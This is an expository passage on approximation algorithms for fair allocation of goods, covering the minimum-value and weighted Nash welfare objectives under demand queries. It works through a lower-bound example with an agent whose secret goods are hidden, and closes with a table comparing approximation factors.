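Demand queries are less powerful when the result depends heavily on one agent. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues studied the minimum value and weighted Nash welfare, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. The AI models GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 contributed the main algorithmic ideas. For the worst-off agent, the new factor is on the order of √n, compared with an earlier 2n − 1. For weighted Nash welfare, it is on the order of

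Γ(w) = (nw₁)^(w₁/2) × (nw₂)^(w₂/2) × … × (nwₙ)^(wₙ/2).

With equal weights, Γ(w) is 1. If one of 100 agents has half the weight and the others share the rest equally, Γ(w) is about 2.2. If that agent has 99% of the weight, it is about 9.5. Γ(w) never exceeds √n. Both algorithms first assign individual goods by a random matching and then hand out bundles, without using a moving knife.

The referee cannot do much better with a polynomial number of queries, even by combining value, demand and XOS queries. For example, suppose there are 5,000 rows of 100 goods. For each row, 99 agents each want any one good from it and value it at 100. One further agent, Ann, has one secret good in each row. She values a bundle at either the largest number of goods it contains from a single row or 20 times the fraction of the 5,000 secret goods it contains, whichever is higher.

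If all the other agents get something, Ann can have at most one good from each row. The best allocation gives her the secret goods, worth 20. If the referee chooses blindly, he finds about 50 of the secret goods, which are worth only 0.2, so Ann values her bundle at 1. A demand query at equal prices doesn't help, because a full row is worth more to Ann than the secret goods and costs less. Other prices chosen without knowledge of the secret goods almost certainly fail too.

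Ann's loss reduces the minimum value by a factor of 20. If all agents have equal weights, it hardly affects Nash welfare, because she is one of 495,001 agents, but it would matter if she had most of the weight. Using larger examples of this kind, Chen and colleagues prove that the factor √n for the worst-off agent is within about √(ln n) of the best possible. The same holds for the factor Γ(w) for weighted Nash welfare.

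| Aim | Valuations | Queries | Factor | Moving knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | Additive | None, values listed | Slightly below 1.45 | No |
| Nash welfare | Submodular | Value | 4 + ε | No |
| Nash welfare | XOS or subadditive | Value | 8n | Yes |
| Nash welfare | XOS or subadditive | Demand | About 375,000 | No |
| Weighted Nash welfare | Subadditive | Demand | Order of Γ(w), at most √n | No |
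| Minimum value | Additive | None, values listed | Order of √n | No |
| Minimum value | Submodular | Value | Order of √n | No |
| Minimum value | XOS or subadditive | Value | 8n | Yes |
| Minimum value | Subadditive | Demand | Order of √n | No |

For maximizing the worst-off agent's value under additive or submodular valuations, other algorithms achieve a factor on the order of m^ε for any fixed ε > 0, which is better than √n unless there are vastly more goods than agents. A stronger guarantee is possible when each good is worth little compared with the highest possible minimum. For submodular valuations, *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (2025) guarantees every agent about 63% of that minimum, minus the value of one good. If the highest possible minimum is 100 and no good is worth more than 5 to anyone, every agent gets at least about 58.
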